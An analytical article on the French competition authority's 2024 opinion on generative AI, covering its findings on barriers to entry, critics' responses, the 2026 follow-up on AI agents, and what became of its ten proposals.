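# Reception and criticism of the French competition authority's 2024 opinion on generative AI

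## What the 2024 opinion said

*Opinion 24-A-05 on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector* is an advisory study published on 28 June 2024 by the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority. It covers the firms that build generative AI models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the firms that supply them with chips, computing power, data and money. The Autorité mainly concluded that newcomers face very high costs in building a large model from scratch, and that a few big technology companies have advantages that smaller rivals cannot easily copy. It thought existing law could deal with most of the abuses that might follow, and it made ten proposals.

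### Legal status and procedure

A 2008 French law created the Autorité de la concurrence to replace an older competition council. The law made the authority responsible for reviewing mergers, gave it its own investigators, and allowed it to issue opinions on its own initiative.

As an enforcer, the Autorité can investigate companies and fine those that broke the law. As an adviser, it makes recommendations to government and parliament, and it can open an inquiry into a whole sector on its own initiative. The 2024 opinion is part of its advisory work. The Autorité wrote that it did not aim to classify anyone's behaviour under the French and EU rules on cartels and abuse of dominance, and that it was not ruling on whether any practice was lawful. The opinion names Microsoft and Nvidia as sources of risk, but it does not find that either broke the law. No company had to change anything, and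 the public bodies that received proposals were free to ignore them. The Autorité did add, as a mild warning, that its departments would monitor the risks it had described.

The Autorité opened its inquiry on 8 February 2024 with a press release, *Generative artificial intelligence*, that already named its concerns: a concentrated cloud sector, control of data, the capture of skilled staff, and big companies' investments in start-ups. The opinion covers much the same list. The Autorité was testing suspicions it already held, which matters when judging findings that match them.

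Around 40 stakeholders and 10 associations responded to a public consultation that closed on 22 March. The Autorité also interviewed companies and other regulators, including the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which had begun work on the subject earlier. On 29 May it held a hearing with Google, Microsoft, the French model developer Mistral AI, the telecoms company Orange, the start-up and investor association France Digitale, and the government's Directorate General for Enterprise. The inquiry took less than five months. Much of the evidence is testimony that the Autorité usually attributes to "one stakeholder", so readers often cannot tell whether a complaint about a cloud provider came from a customer or a rival.

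### The barriers to entry

A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that protects existing firms from new competitors. Among these barriers, the Autorité was most concerned about those facing anyone who wants to make a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Training sets the model's internal numerical values, or weights. A developer may then fine-tune the model for a particular job using a smaller set of data, such as legal texts. Inference is the stage when the finished model produces answers for users.

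The opinion first discussed the chips needed for training, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, which perform thousands of operations in parallel. One respondent told the Autorité that training a leading model of about 70 billion parameters (weights) took 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs for a few weeks. Another put the price of Nvidia's H100, then the benchmark chip, at €30,000 to €40,000. At that price, buying the chips would cost between €30 million and €80 million, excluding electricity, cooling and buildings. Chips were also in short supply, and most developers wrote their code for CUDA, Nvidia software that works only with Nvidia's chips.

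Few firms could pay for all that themselves (the Autorité mentioned Meta and Samsung), so most rented computing power from cloud providers. The largest of these, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are known as hyperscalers. They also run Model-as-a-Service (MaaS) marketplaces, where developers sell their AI models and customers can use models from several firms. Google's marketplace had more than 130 models at the time, some of them Google's own.

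Data was a less clear-cut barrier. Most training data came from publicly accessible sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of the web whose May 2024 edition held almost 3 billion pages. But the amounts used were growing fast. Meta reported training Llama 3 on seven times as much data as Llama 2, released less than a year before. Access was also getting harder as publishers sued and websites raised their prices. Respondents feared that public data would run short and that private collections, which few companies own, would matter more.

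Few people could do this work, though a developer does not need many of them. Mistral AI had 22 employees in December 2023, a few months after it announced its first model. Developers do need a lot of money. Companies in the sector raised over $22 billion in 2023, up from around $4 billion in 2022, and the Autorité cited estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost over $4 million and GPT-4 over $78 million. Developers also have to keep spending because they soon have to replace each model with a better one.

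### What might lower them

The Autorité pointed to public supercomputers as one way to lower these barriers. Researchers can use them for free if they publish their work. A French university team had trained the bilingual model CroissantLLM on one of them, Jean Zay. But the scale is modest. Jean Zay was about to receive 1,456 H100 chips, while Meta had trained Llama 3 on two clusters of 24,000 GPUs each. A company also cannot run a commercial service on a machine it may use for only a few weeks or months.

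The Autorité also saw hope in better engineering. Some models use only a portion of their parameters for each question. Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B, for example, used 39 billion of its 141 billion. Developers were also working on smaller models, cheaper fine-tuning methods, and synthetic data (training material generated by another AI model). The Autorité was cautious about how much these advances would change in the short term. It cited Stanford University figures, according to which Google's Gemini Ultra, released in late 2023, took nearly seven million times as much computation to train as a Google model from 2017.

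The opinion also discussed open source, a term used loosely in AI. It usually means that a developer publishes a model's weights but not the training data or code. Others can then fine-tune the model and build products on it, which helps competition further down the value chain. Published weights do little for a firm that wants to train its own foundation model, because it has to produce its own.

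### The advantages of the largest companies

Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft were present at every level from computing power to consumer products, and Amazon, Apple, Meta and Nvidia were present at some. The Autorité argued that this presence eased each of the problems above for them. Big companies buy chips in bulk; Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. Several also design their own chips. Alphabet has YouTube's videos to train on, and could also pay $60 million a year for data from the discussion site Reddit. Most of the large companies replied that their data gave them less of an edge than it seemed, since so much data is free to everyone. The Autorité disagreed, reasoning that developers would not be signing deals with publishers if public data were enough.

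Size brings further benefits. A company with many users can spread the fixed cost of training over all of them and put one model into many products. It also uses their feedback to improve the model, which attracts more users.

The Autorité considered it premature to define the relevant markets or draw firm conclusions about market power, because models varied so much and the ways of selling them were still taking shape. In some cases, it suggested looking at whole ecosystems of linked products instead of individual markets. This is somewhat at odds with its remark that Nvidia "appears to have a dominant position" in components for training, since competition law defines dominance in relation to a market. The Autorité's investigators were already looking into the graphics card sector.

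### The risks

The risks in the opinion are mostly things that companies could do, with a smaller number that the Autorité saw them doing.

Lock-in is the best documented of the opinion's concerns. Cloud credits are free or discounted cloud use that providers offer to win customers, often start-ups. Google offered AI start-ups up to $350,000 over two years, $150,000 more than it offered other start-ups. Amazon offered up to $100,000, and up to $300,000 more to start-ups that used its own AI chips. The Autorité worried that start-ups would choose a provider for its credits and then find it too expensive or too difficult to leave. Some cloud tools made leaving even harder, because customers who built a model with them could not take it elsewhere. France's SREN law on securing and regulating the digital space, which dates from 21 May 2024, five weeks before the opinion, limits credits to one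 year and forbids exclusivity clauses.

The Autorité was concerned about exclusive deals in two situations. A cloud provider might make itself a developer's only supplier and only route to customers. A rich developer might also secure exclusive rights to a publisher's content, or pay so much for it that smaller rivals could not match the price. The Autorité noted, however, that a publisher that sells its articles to one developer can still sell them to another, perhaps for less, though it knew of no press publisher that had yet done so.

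Tying means making customers take one product to get another. A company that leads in office software, search or smartphones could build its AI assistant into those products and leave rival assistants with few ways to reach users. The Autorité cited Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview as examples of such integration, but did not find either unlawful.

A minority investment is a purchase of shares that does not give the buyer control. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and Mistral AI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, another model developer. The Autorité accepted that start-ups need this money and that such deals are not a problem in themselves. But an investor may compete less hard against a company whose revenue it shares, learn its rivals' secrets, or favour that company as a supplier. Merger review generally does not cover these deals because it applies only where the buyer gains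 control. Authorities can examine them afterwards under other rules if they know enough about the terms, but the Autorité complained that they often did not.

The opinion gave less space to some other risks. Microsoft had hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, which might amount to removing a competitor. Respondents had no particular concerns about restrictions on staff mobility, though. Licences for open models can contain restrictive terms. Almost no respondents worried about collusion.

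### The ten proposals

Two of the Autorité's proposals rely on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that sets advance rules for very large digital platforms. Those rules bind a company only once the European Commission, which enforces the DMA and EU competition law, has designated it as a gatekeeper, a company that controls an important gateway between businesses and users. The proposals were:

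1. The Commission should watch MaaS services closely and assess whether to designate the companies that provide them as gatekeepers.
2. The DGCCRF, the French directorate for competition policy, consumer affairs and fraud control, should pay particular attention to AI when it applies the SREN law's rules on cloud credits.
3. The EU's AI Office and the French authority responsible for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, should make sure that the Act does not hold back smaller firms and that the largest do not misuse it.
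4. Competition enforcers should stay vigilant and, if necessary, use all their tools quickly.
5. Europe should keep investing in supercomputers so that as many parties as possible can get computing power.
6. The government or the operators of public supercomputers could look into letting companies use them for a fee, with priority for research.
7. Public authorities should set criteria for how open a model must be if its developer trains it on a public supercomputer.
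8. Public authorities could encourage rights holders to price their data according to its use and to sell it in bundles.
9. Public and private bodies should make more data available for training and fine-tuning, and should circulate more material in French.
10. The Commission could ask gatekeepers that report a merger to list their minority investments in the same sector.

The eighth proposal depends on a distinction between training and grounding. Grounding is supplying a trained model with outside content, such as news articles, when it answers a question. The Autorité considers press articles very valuable for grounding but much less so for training, where they are a small part of a very large dataset.

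Most of the opinion's ten proposals need no new law. The Autorité's press release, *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), omits the "most" and describes the recommendations in its heading as requiring no new legislation. The opinion is more careful, and its first proposal works without a change in the law only if the European Commission accepts that model-as-a-service falls within a category the Digital Markets Act already covers.

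### The limits of the study

The Autorité mainly studied the upstream part of the sector, where companies design, train and fine-tune models. It dealt only incidentally with the downstream part, where products reach consumers, and did not examine how AI might affect competition in the rest of the economy. It returned to the downstream part in January 2026, when it announced an inquiry in *Conversational agents*.

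The opinion is also limited by a technical assumption. Its whole analysis presumes that the sector is based on large language models, which generate text and have a great many parameters. The Autorité wrote that it would have to analyse competition afresh if developers moved beyond them.

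## The dispute over the diagnosis

Benoît Cœuré, the president of the Autorité de la concurrence, was harsher about the industry than the opinion was. On 28 June 2024, the day the opinion was published, he told the newspaper Le Figaro that generative AI could become the "antitrust museum of horrors if left unchecked". *Competition & AI*, an online file about the Autorité's work in the field, still includes the remark.

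### The Nvidia investigation

Three days later, Reuters reported that the Autorité was about to charge Nvidia with anticompetitive practices, and other outlets covered the opinion and the expected charges together. SiliconANGLE's *France poised to slap Nvidia with antitrust charges* (2024) cited the opinion's passages on the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software and Nvidia's investment in CoreWeave, an AI cloud provider. The Decoder's *Nvidia faces potential antitrust charges in France over alleged anti-competitive practices* (2024) mentioned the same two concerns. Readers could easily have concluded that the Autorité had set out its case against Nvidia in the opinion.

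Investigators raided Nvidia's French offices in September 2023, months before the Autorité opened the inquiry that led to the opinion. The raid came out of earlier work on cloud computing. The Autorité can call dependence on one supplier a risk in an opinion, but it has to prove an abuse to fine that supplier. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE that the law does not punish exclusivity in itself, and he thought an abuse would be difficult to prove. Another analyst, Rob Enderle, called the investigation premature in such a young industry and attributed Nvidia's position to 20 years of investment that its rivals had not made.

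Enderle also objected to the opinion's inclusion of price fixing as a risk, arguing that Nvidia had nobody to fix prices with. This assumes that price fixing means a cartel. The Autorité listed it alongside production restrictions, unfair contract terms and discrimination, which looks more like a list of what a single powerful supplier might do to its customers. EU law prohibits a dominant firm from imposing unfair prices even if it acts alone, so the objection is probably mistaken.

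Cœuré confirmed the investigation in mid-July 2024 but was less definite than Reuters's sources. The Decoder quoted him as saying that Nvidia would face charges "if the investigation is fruitful". Stanciuc (2026), in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, reported that Umberto Berkani, the Autorité's general rapporteur, had told journalists on 9 July 2026 that the investigation was near its end but had given no date for a ruling. At that point the Autorité had neither cleared nor fined Nvidia, so the case is not yet evidence for or against what the opinion said about the company.

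### A statement of priorities?

The lawyers Marc Barennes and Stefano Belle saw a looser connection between the opinion and enforcement. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, a post for The Platform Law Blog, they argued that companies should read the opinion as a clear statement of the authority's priorities rather than a mere preliminary analysis. They recommended that companies use it as a framework for checking their own practices.

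This is sensible advice about an active enforcer. The Autorité imposed €1.4 billion in fines in 2024 (Djamdji and Nielson, 2025, *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2024*). But the priorities were not new. In March 2024, three months before the opinion, the Autorité had fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments it had made to press publishers. Among other things, Google had used their content to train its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, without telling them. Like the Nvidia raid, that fine suggests the Autorité was already acting on the concerns it set out in the opinion.

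### Whether the market will tip

The economic argument is about whether the AI market will tip, as the markets for search engines and social networks did. In those markets, customers gathered around one or two companies until rivals could no longer catch up.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) thinks regulators assume too readily that this will happen again. ICLE describes itself as a non-profit research centre and does not name its funders in its comments. It wrote them in early 2026 for the Autorité's consultation on conversational agents, the inquiry that led to the 2026 agents opinion, so they are not a reply to the 2024 opinion. The comments cite the 2024 opinion only in four footnotes. Three cite it as an example of regulators worrying about partnerships or about large platforms building AI into their services. The fourth cites it alongside academic papers, including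 work by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, to support ICLE's own claim that AI differs from earlier platforms.

ICLE accepts that regulators can act too late but considers acting too early just as dangerous, because officials would have to predict where the technology is going and how fast.

Cœuré had answered this kind of argument a year earlier. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best of the time. At the business day of the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, Cœuré welcomed DeepSeek as evidence that other technical approaches were possible and that an endless race for size was not inevitable. But he did not think it justified inaction, because he believed it was too late to intervene usefully once a market had irreversibly tipped. The Autorité also planned to examine whether models that need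 less computing power might lower the barriers to entry.

In his reply, Cœuré partly concedes the point about how high the barriers are and shifts his emphasis to the harm of intervening too late. This argument holds only if the market is reasonably likely to tip. If a leader can lose its position within a couple of years, waiting does much less harm than he suggested.

### Who leads, and by what measure

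The best French evidence on this came two years after the 2024 opinion, in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*. The Autorité examined AI agents, ranging from chatbots to systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. It reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide sector in May 2026.

The Autorité took this figure from the data company Sensor Tower, via an article on the French site 01net. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, gave the underlying shares as 46.4% for OpenAI's ChatGPT, 27.7% for Google's Gemini and about 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), the measure counts unique users across mobile apps and the web. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question therefore counts as much as someone who works with it all day. The figure also leaves out revenue and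 is a poor guide to how much businesses use the models inside their own software.

Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. The sector is concentrated by either measure, but in this one DeepSeek, the newcomer Cœuré had welcomed, takes Claude's place. The Autorité's press release, *AI agents*, describes the 84% as a share of "the market", while the full text refers to the worldwide sector. The full text is more careful, because in competition law an authority has to define a market by asking which products customers treat as substitutes.

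The 84% figure also describes the downstream end of the industry, while the 2024 opinion was mainly about the upstream end, so the figure is not a direct test of the opinion's diagnosis. Still, all three leaders train their own models. A company can launch an agent without doing so (Perplexity relies on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others), but no such company has reached the top three. This fits the Autorité's view that the highest barriers are upstream, although three firms are a small sample.

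Two of the three are also fairly new. OpenAI dates from 2015 and launched ChatGPT in 2022, while former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. ICLE finds their rise hard to reconcile with the idea that established firms can simply extend their dominance into AI. The Autorité partly agrees, conceding that both won an important place without controlling the whole value chain. But both have some of the largest companies as investors, and OpenAI also gets computing power from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Their success shows that newcomers can take users from the largest companies, but not that they can manage without those companies' investment and computing power, which is closer to what worried the Autorité in 2024.

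### Economies of scale

The Autorité argued in its 2024 opinion that a company with many users can spread the fixed cost of training over all of them. Respondents to the 2026 consultation told the Autorité that the barriers it had found in training still existed.

ICLE cites investors' repeated funding of new AI firms as evidence against high barriers to entry. One of its examples is a January 2026 report that Anthropic was raising $10 billion at a $350 billion valuation. This shows that capital is available to an entrant that investors believe in, but it is weak evidence of low barriers because the entrant needs $10 billion.

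ICLE has a better case downstream. A company that wants to offer an agent can pay to use someone else's model or run one whose weights are public. Amazon's marketplace offers more than 100 models and Google's more than 200. Apple and Amazon use other companies' models in their products, though the Autorité presumes they could afford to train the models they need.

Companies that rent a model also become dependent on its supplier, which is often a direct competitor. The supplier controls updates, can raise its prices, and may forbid customers to use the model's answers to develop a rival one. Governments can also interfere. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the restriction a few weeks later, but the Autorité thinks this could happen again. Models with public weights avoid much of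 this, though they may not stay good enough to compete.

The 2026 inquiry also complicated the scale argument, though neither side emphasises this. Running a model for its users can cost far more in total than training it. The Autorité cites a study by the consultancy EY that put the cost of a single response at 4 cents in 2023 and that of an average complex task, which an agent carries out in several steps, at $1.20 in 2026. Unlike training costs, these costs grow with use, so size alone helps less. Size still helps companies that can get computing more cheaply than others, presumably including Google, which designs its own chips and owns its data centres.

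### Feedback from users

ICLE and the Autorité agree more about direct network effects than their general positions suggest. A messaging service has these effects because each person who joins makes it more useful to everyone else. ICLE argues that they are weak for AI models. The Autorité found much the same for agents, since nobody benefits immediately when someone else uses ChatGPT, and this may help new firms.

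The Autorité's remaining argument is indirect. More use gives the developer more data about what people ask and whether the answers satisfied them, which it can use to improve the product. A large audience also attracts software firms, payment companies and advertisers, some of whom make the agent more useful. ICLE accepts that data feedback exists but doubts that it determines which developer wins.

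ChatGPT's recent record partly supports ICLE's position. According to ICLE's comments, ChatGPT had about 86% of worldwide chatbot traffic between April 2024 and March 2025, and roughly 65% in January 2026. Its share of unique users, as measured by Sensor Tower, fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. The two measures can't be compared directly, but ChatGPT lost ground on both. If feedback were as powerful as it is on a social network, the most popular product should have pulled further ahead.

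But Google gained much of that ground. Gemini grew from 400 million monthly users to more than 900 million in the year to May 2026, with help from Google's other products. Rivals can evidently overtake or at least catch a leader in this sector, but it is less clear that they can do so without reach like Google's. Claude is the best evidence that they can, since Sensor Tower found that its US share had more than tripled.

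Many people also use several agents at once, which makes the market less likely to tip towards a single provider. The Autorité expects using several agents to become harder, because agents keep a history of each user and tailor their answers to it. A user who switches may have to build up that history again.

### Scarce data

On data, ICLE largely agrees with the big companies that played down their advantage in 2024. It argues that private data matters less as datasets expand and synthetic data becomes more common, and that the big platforms have not used their data to gain a decisive lead over start-ups. ChatGPT's early success supports this, since OpenAI had no equivalent of YouTube or Facebook to train on.

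By 2026 the Autorité had put more weight on other kinds of data. An agent needs current information to answer many questions, and a company with a search engine can already find and rank it. One respondent to the consultation attributed the superiority of Google's tools to this advantage. The Autorité considers this barrier particularly high for general-purpose agents and those that deal with news. In professional uses, a client's own documents might replace outside data, so specialists have more room to compete. Several already sell agents to French lawyers. This supports ICLE's argument that AI uses are too varied for the whole market to tip towards one company.

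Competitors can buy some of the data they lack. OpenAI has agreements with more than a dozen press publishers, and Mistral AI signed one with the news agency Agence France-Presse in January 2025. But the Google fine shows an advantage that is harder to buy. The Autorité found that Google gave publishers no way to keep their content out of its AI model without affecting their visibility on its other services. A start-up has no such leverage over publishers. ICLE's argument that data is becoming more plentiful does not really address this advantage, which came from Google's position in search and not from the amount of data available.

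### Ownership of several levels

In 2024 the Autorité was concerned about companies that own everything from computing power to consumer products. In 2026 it mainly found that firms can enter the AI agent sector more easily than they can grow there, and it attributed much of that difficulty to distribution. Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android phones, which more than seven in ten French smartphone owners use. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta AI is available inside WhatsApp, which has 3 billion users. Every respondent to the consultation told the Autorité that access to users was crucial, and one thought it was often a bigger obstacle than model quality.

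ICLE replies that integration can improve products and does not guarantee success. Its test case is Meta AI, which had about 0.2% of the market between April 2024 and March 2025, and still less than 1% in January 2026, despite its integration into WhatsApp. But the Meta figure may leave out people who use the assistant inside WhatsApp. ICLE's ChatGPT figure for the same period is a share of chatbot traffic, and the Meta figure may come from the same kind of data. Meta also did not offer the assistant in Europe until 2025.

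ICLE also cites an American judge, Amit Mehta, who declined to bar Google from favouring Gemini in its Chrome browser, reasoning that every company in this competitive business promotes its own AI in its own products. But he was choosing a remedy in a case about search, not deciding whether such favouritism is lawful in Europe.

Anthropic has got around the problem by being available almost everywhere, including on the three largest cloud marketplaces and inside Microsoft 365 and the workplace messaging service Slack. The Autorité rightly presents this as a success, but some of those channels belong to Anthropic's competitors, who could make access harder.

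Meta did something similar in January 2026, when it shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp's interface for businesses. It then replaced the ban with fees, which the Commission considered just as effective at keeping rivals out, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. In June the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while it investigated. In comments written before that order, ICLE doubted that Meta's integration of its own assistant would do much harm, given how well ChatGPT was doing. But it acknowledged that not all the companies trying to reach people through WhatsApp were in ChatGPT's position. Smaller ones such as Luzia and Zapia had no distribution channel of their own.

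## Responses to the recommendations and what became of them

The Autorité's first proposal asked the Commission to consider bringing the cloud marketplaces that sell access to AI models (MaaS) under the DMA. Small AI firms often have to reach their customers through channels like these, which larger competitors own. By early December 2026 the Commission was reportedly about to apply the DMA to two of the three largest cloud providers, though for its own reasons. The second proposal, on cloud credits, had made less progress. In May 2026 the French government still had not adopted the decree that the new limits needed.

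### Model marketplaces and the Digital Markets Act

The DMA applies only to the "core platform services" listed in its Article 2. These include cloud computing services and virtual assistants, but not MaaS. The Autorité de la concurrence thought some marketplaces might still count as cloud computing services if the Commission interpreted the category that way. The Commission could then designate a provider that exceeded the DMA's numerical thresholds, or investigate one that fell short of them and designate it on other grounds. It would also have to check that the marketplace connected businesses with end users.

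This last condition could be difficult to meet. An app store connects developers directly with the people who use their apps, but a company that gets a model from a cloud marketplace may build it into its own product, whose users may never hear of the marketplace. Large services can also fail the condition. In its annual report on the DMA for 2025, the European Commission noted that several services had met the size thresholds but that it did not consider them important gateways.

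If MaaS did not fit an existing category, the Commission could investigate whether to add one, but adding one would mean revising the law. The Autorité mentioned this option only in a footnote.

Umberto Berkani, the Autorité's general rapporteur, made a good case for using the DMA when he testified on 5 May 2026 to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence. He explained that dominance is hard to prove when three companies share 80% of a market (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2026). An authority must prove dominance before it can punish an abuse of it. The DMA avoids this problem. It is also faster because the authority does not have to define a market and calculate shares before acting.

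Berkani also gave a reason for caution, which was that rules that apply automatically have to make economic sense in every situation. He said the DMA should leave new kinds of abuse to ordinary competition law. In 2024 the Autorité was mostly describing possible problems in AI, so it had little case experience to turn into rules. ICLE's general warning against acting too early therefore applies more strongly to automatic rules than to competition law, which works case by case. But some of the likely problems are old ones. A marketplace that sells its owner's models alongside rivals' models may favour its owner's, and Berkani pointed out that authorities had long dealt with such favouritism in telecoms and energy.

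The European Commission started with cloud computing as a whole, announcing three investigations on 18 November 2025 (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Two were about whether to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), although neither met the Act's thresholds. The third was about whether the DMA's existing obligations work for cloud services. The Commission hoped to finish the first two within 12 months and the third within 18, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Launches DMA Investigation into US Hyperscalers over Market Power*.

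On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, they should be gatekeepers for their cloud services, AWS and Azure. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (European Commission, 2026) described the services as an important gateway between businesses and their customers. Amazon objected that designation could deter investment and innovation in Europe, ITPro reported. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted a decision, but November passed without one being issued. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not made the designations, though two unnamed sources had told Reuters they were coming. Once designated, the companies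 would have six months to comply.

The Commission's investigations into AWS and Azure are close to what the Autorité wanted, but there is little reason to credit its opinion for them. In its annual report, the Commission explains the investigations by citing the importance of cloud computing to businesses and the wider European economy. It also did not investigate Google Cloud, which has a large AI marketplace, and this would be strange if AI marketplaces had been the main concern. Designation might still help model developers if the Commission treats the marketplaces as part of AWS and Azure.

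The European Commission also reviewed the DMA itself and concluded, in a question-and-answer page on the review, that it was too early to change the legislation. Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* explains that the Commission left room for targeted changes to cloud companies' obligations. The Commission also planned to apply the DMA to AI built into services it had already designated, or AI that fitted an existing category such as virtual assistants. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Digital Markets Act* that the Commission had not ruled out investigating a new category for AI.

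Respondents to the review's consultation broadly supported applying the DMA to both cloud and AI, according to Tech Policy Press. The Open Markets Institute, which wants stricter rules for the largest technology companies, complained that the review contained no concrete measures on AI, and the consultation responses gave that complaint some support. The institute wanted the Commission to designate the dominant AI assistants immediately and to investigate whether foundation models needed their own category. These demands go well beyond what the Autorité requested in 2024.

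In its 2026 agents opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence repeated that request and added to it. It recommended that the Commission consider classifying AI marketplaces as core platform services. If the Commission designated more companies, it should also guarantee developers access to their marketplaces and fair, non-discriminatory visibility on them. Evidently the Autorité did not think the AWS and Azure investigations had settled the matter. Most respondents wanted a stable legal framework, and the Autorité did not ask for a new AI law. It recommended trying non-binding measures first and making any new rules at EU level.

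### Cloud credits

The start-up association France Digitale was the source of the 2024 opinion's list of possible abuses by chip suppliers. Its director general, Maya Noël, explained the association's position on cloud credits to the National Assembly inquiry on 16 April 2026.

In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 29* (2026), Noël calls cloud credits anticompetitive and a way of locking customers in. She says the hyperscalers sell cloud services, office software and AI, and can offer one almost free to a customer who buys another. A company that uses Microsoft's office software, for example, might get Azure credits as part of a wider deal. She adds that start-ups have to move quickly and watch their cash, so they may take the credits even when a French alternative exists, especially if it does not quite meet their technical needs.

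The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, asked whether the association had acted on this view by lobbying the finance ministry to weaken the SREN law's limits on credits, and Noël said no. Latombe also recalled that some medical start-ups had disparaged SecNumCloud, a French security standard for cloud services, while parliament was debating the law, and said that all of them had AWS credits. If he is right, a provider can use credits to gain political allies as well as customers. The Autorité did not discuss this risk in its proposal. Noël admitted that it is difficult to confront a supplier you depend on.

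Berkani was much less concerned about credits. Although the Autorité had written in 2024 that lock-in practices seemed to be intensifying, he told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that its view of credits was "nuanced", since they had advantages for customers and some providers. The Autorité had mainly feared that purely French rules would force companies to make complicated adjustments when European rules took effect in 2027. Those difficulties had not arisen, because the government had still not adopted the decree almost two years after the SREN law. He expected credits to matter less as 2027 approached, and noted that providers were already changing the fees they charge departing customers.

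This is only partly convincing. The Data Act, an EU law, abolishes switching fees from 12 January 2027, which will make it cheaper for start-ups to leave when their credits run out. But abolishing the fees doesn't address technical lock-in, and the Autorité itself noted in 2024 that no European rules covered the credits.

The SREN law might not have dealt with everything Noël described, even with a decree. It bans sellers from making a purchase conditional on a cloud contract where this is an unfair practice. A discount across several products may escape that ban, because the customer can still buy one product alone. The one-year limit on credits is less effective than it seems if a start-up needs only a few months to build its systems around a provider.

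It would also be hard to attribute any later French action on cloud credits to the 2024 opinion. Parliament had passed the SREN law before the opinion came out, and the Autorité had already described lock-in in its 2023 opinion on cloud computing. People tend to bring up the 2023 opinion instead. *La concurrence dans l’offre de services d’informatique en nuage* (2025), which France submitted to the OECD that June, begins with it. When Berkani testified, the presiding deputy asked him about the 2023 opinion, and only Berkani mentioned the one on generative AI.

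### What to charge for content

The eighth proposal, on the price of data, follows from the Autorité's account of what makes data valuable at each stage. The value of training data depends on its quantity and how well it describes things, which favours encyclopaedias and scientific papers. The value of fine-tuning data depends on how specific it is to the task. Data used when a model answers questions needs to be relevant and up to date, so the Autorité valued press articles more for grounding than for training. It wanted rights holders to take account of these differences, for example by setting different prices for different uses.

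A single newspaper's bargaining position can reasonably be described as weak, because a developer can leave that newspaper out and lose very little. But the same is true of almost every other source, and the developer cannot leave all of them out. If each rights holder is paid only for what its own material adds, the total payment may be far less than the whole collection is worth to the developer.

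The Autorité also wanted rights holders to offer their content in bundles, which would partly correct this. It argued that bundles would reduce transaction costs, which could be prohibitive for a developer that had to negotiate with every owner of training data. But publishers that sell together can also withhold a lot of material at once, which could push up the price of training data. Publishers that agree on a joint price would also have to consider the ban on cartels, though an agreement can be exempt if consumers share the benefits.

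Publishers in the 2024 inquiry were mainly worried about developers using their work without permission. A scale of charges does little for a publisher that cannot refuse to let its work be used, as in the Google case. The opinion largely left out the enforcement of intellectual property rights, although the Autorité thought competition law could in principle treat unauthorised use as an abuse.

The Autorité addressed the proposal to public authorities, particularly France's Higher Council for Literary and Artistic Property, which the culture ministry had already assigned to work on the subject. It said authorities "could encourage" rights holders to adopt the new pricing, which left the decision to the rights holders. None of the six recommendations in the 2026 opinion on agents addresses content prices.

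### Computing power and energy

The Autorité wanted public supercomputers to be a lasting alternative to the cloud. The machines need regular investment because training requires the latest chips, and the Autorité suggested that companies could help pay for them through fees. It also wanted operators to prioritize projects with the most open models. These aims may conflict, since a company that pays for computing time will probably expect to keep its model to itself.

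Noël did not comment on these proposals in her testimony to the Assemblée nationale inquiry, but her argument supports their general direction. She attributed Europe's dependence mainly to a lack of European technology, not of regulation. By her figures, the US federal government spent almost $200 billion to support research and development in 2023, compared with 127 billion for the EU and its member states together. If she is right, public investment would do more for French start-ups than gatekeeper rules, which can make large suppliers treat these companies better but cannot create new suppliers.

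Respondents to the 2024 inquiry expected access to computing power to become less of a problem as more companies made AI chips. Electricity has since become a bigger concern. The Autorité had warned in 2024 that electricity might become a barrier to entry, and followed up with a study, dated 17 December 2025, of the competition issues raised by AI's energy and environmental impact (press slides, *Le fonctionnement concurrentiel du secteur des agents d’intelligence artificielle*, 2026).

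Berkani told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that the study had identified two major risks: difficulty in getting energy, and companies reserving more grid capacity than they need. A data centre developer that reserves power without using it can keep a competitor waiting. Competition law may not help, because a developer need not be dominant to do this. Berkani therefore thought the answer was mainly regulatory. The grid operator RTE and the energy regulator were introducing checks that applicants had secured their land before reserving power, and that their projects were making progress. These checks fit the Autorité's diagnosis, but Berkani credited them to RTE and the regulator.

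### Minority investments

The tenth proposal, to add minority investments to the form gatekeepers use to report mergers, would be easy to carry out but would reveal little. Microsoft, for example, would have to list its stake in OpenAI only when it planned to buy another AI company.

The Autorité also described a stricter version, in which gatekeepers would always report such investments and perhaps any exclusivity agreements. That would be much more useful, but it would require amending the DMA, which the Commission ruled out for the time being in its 2026 review.

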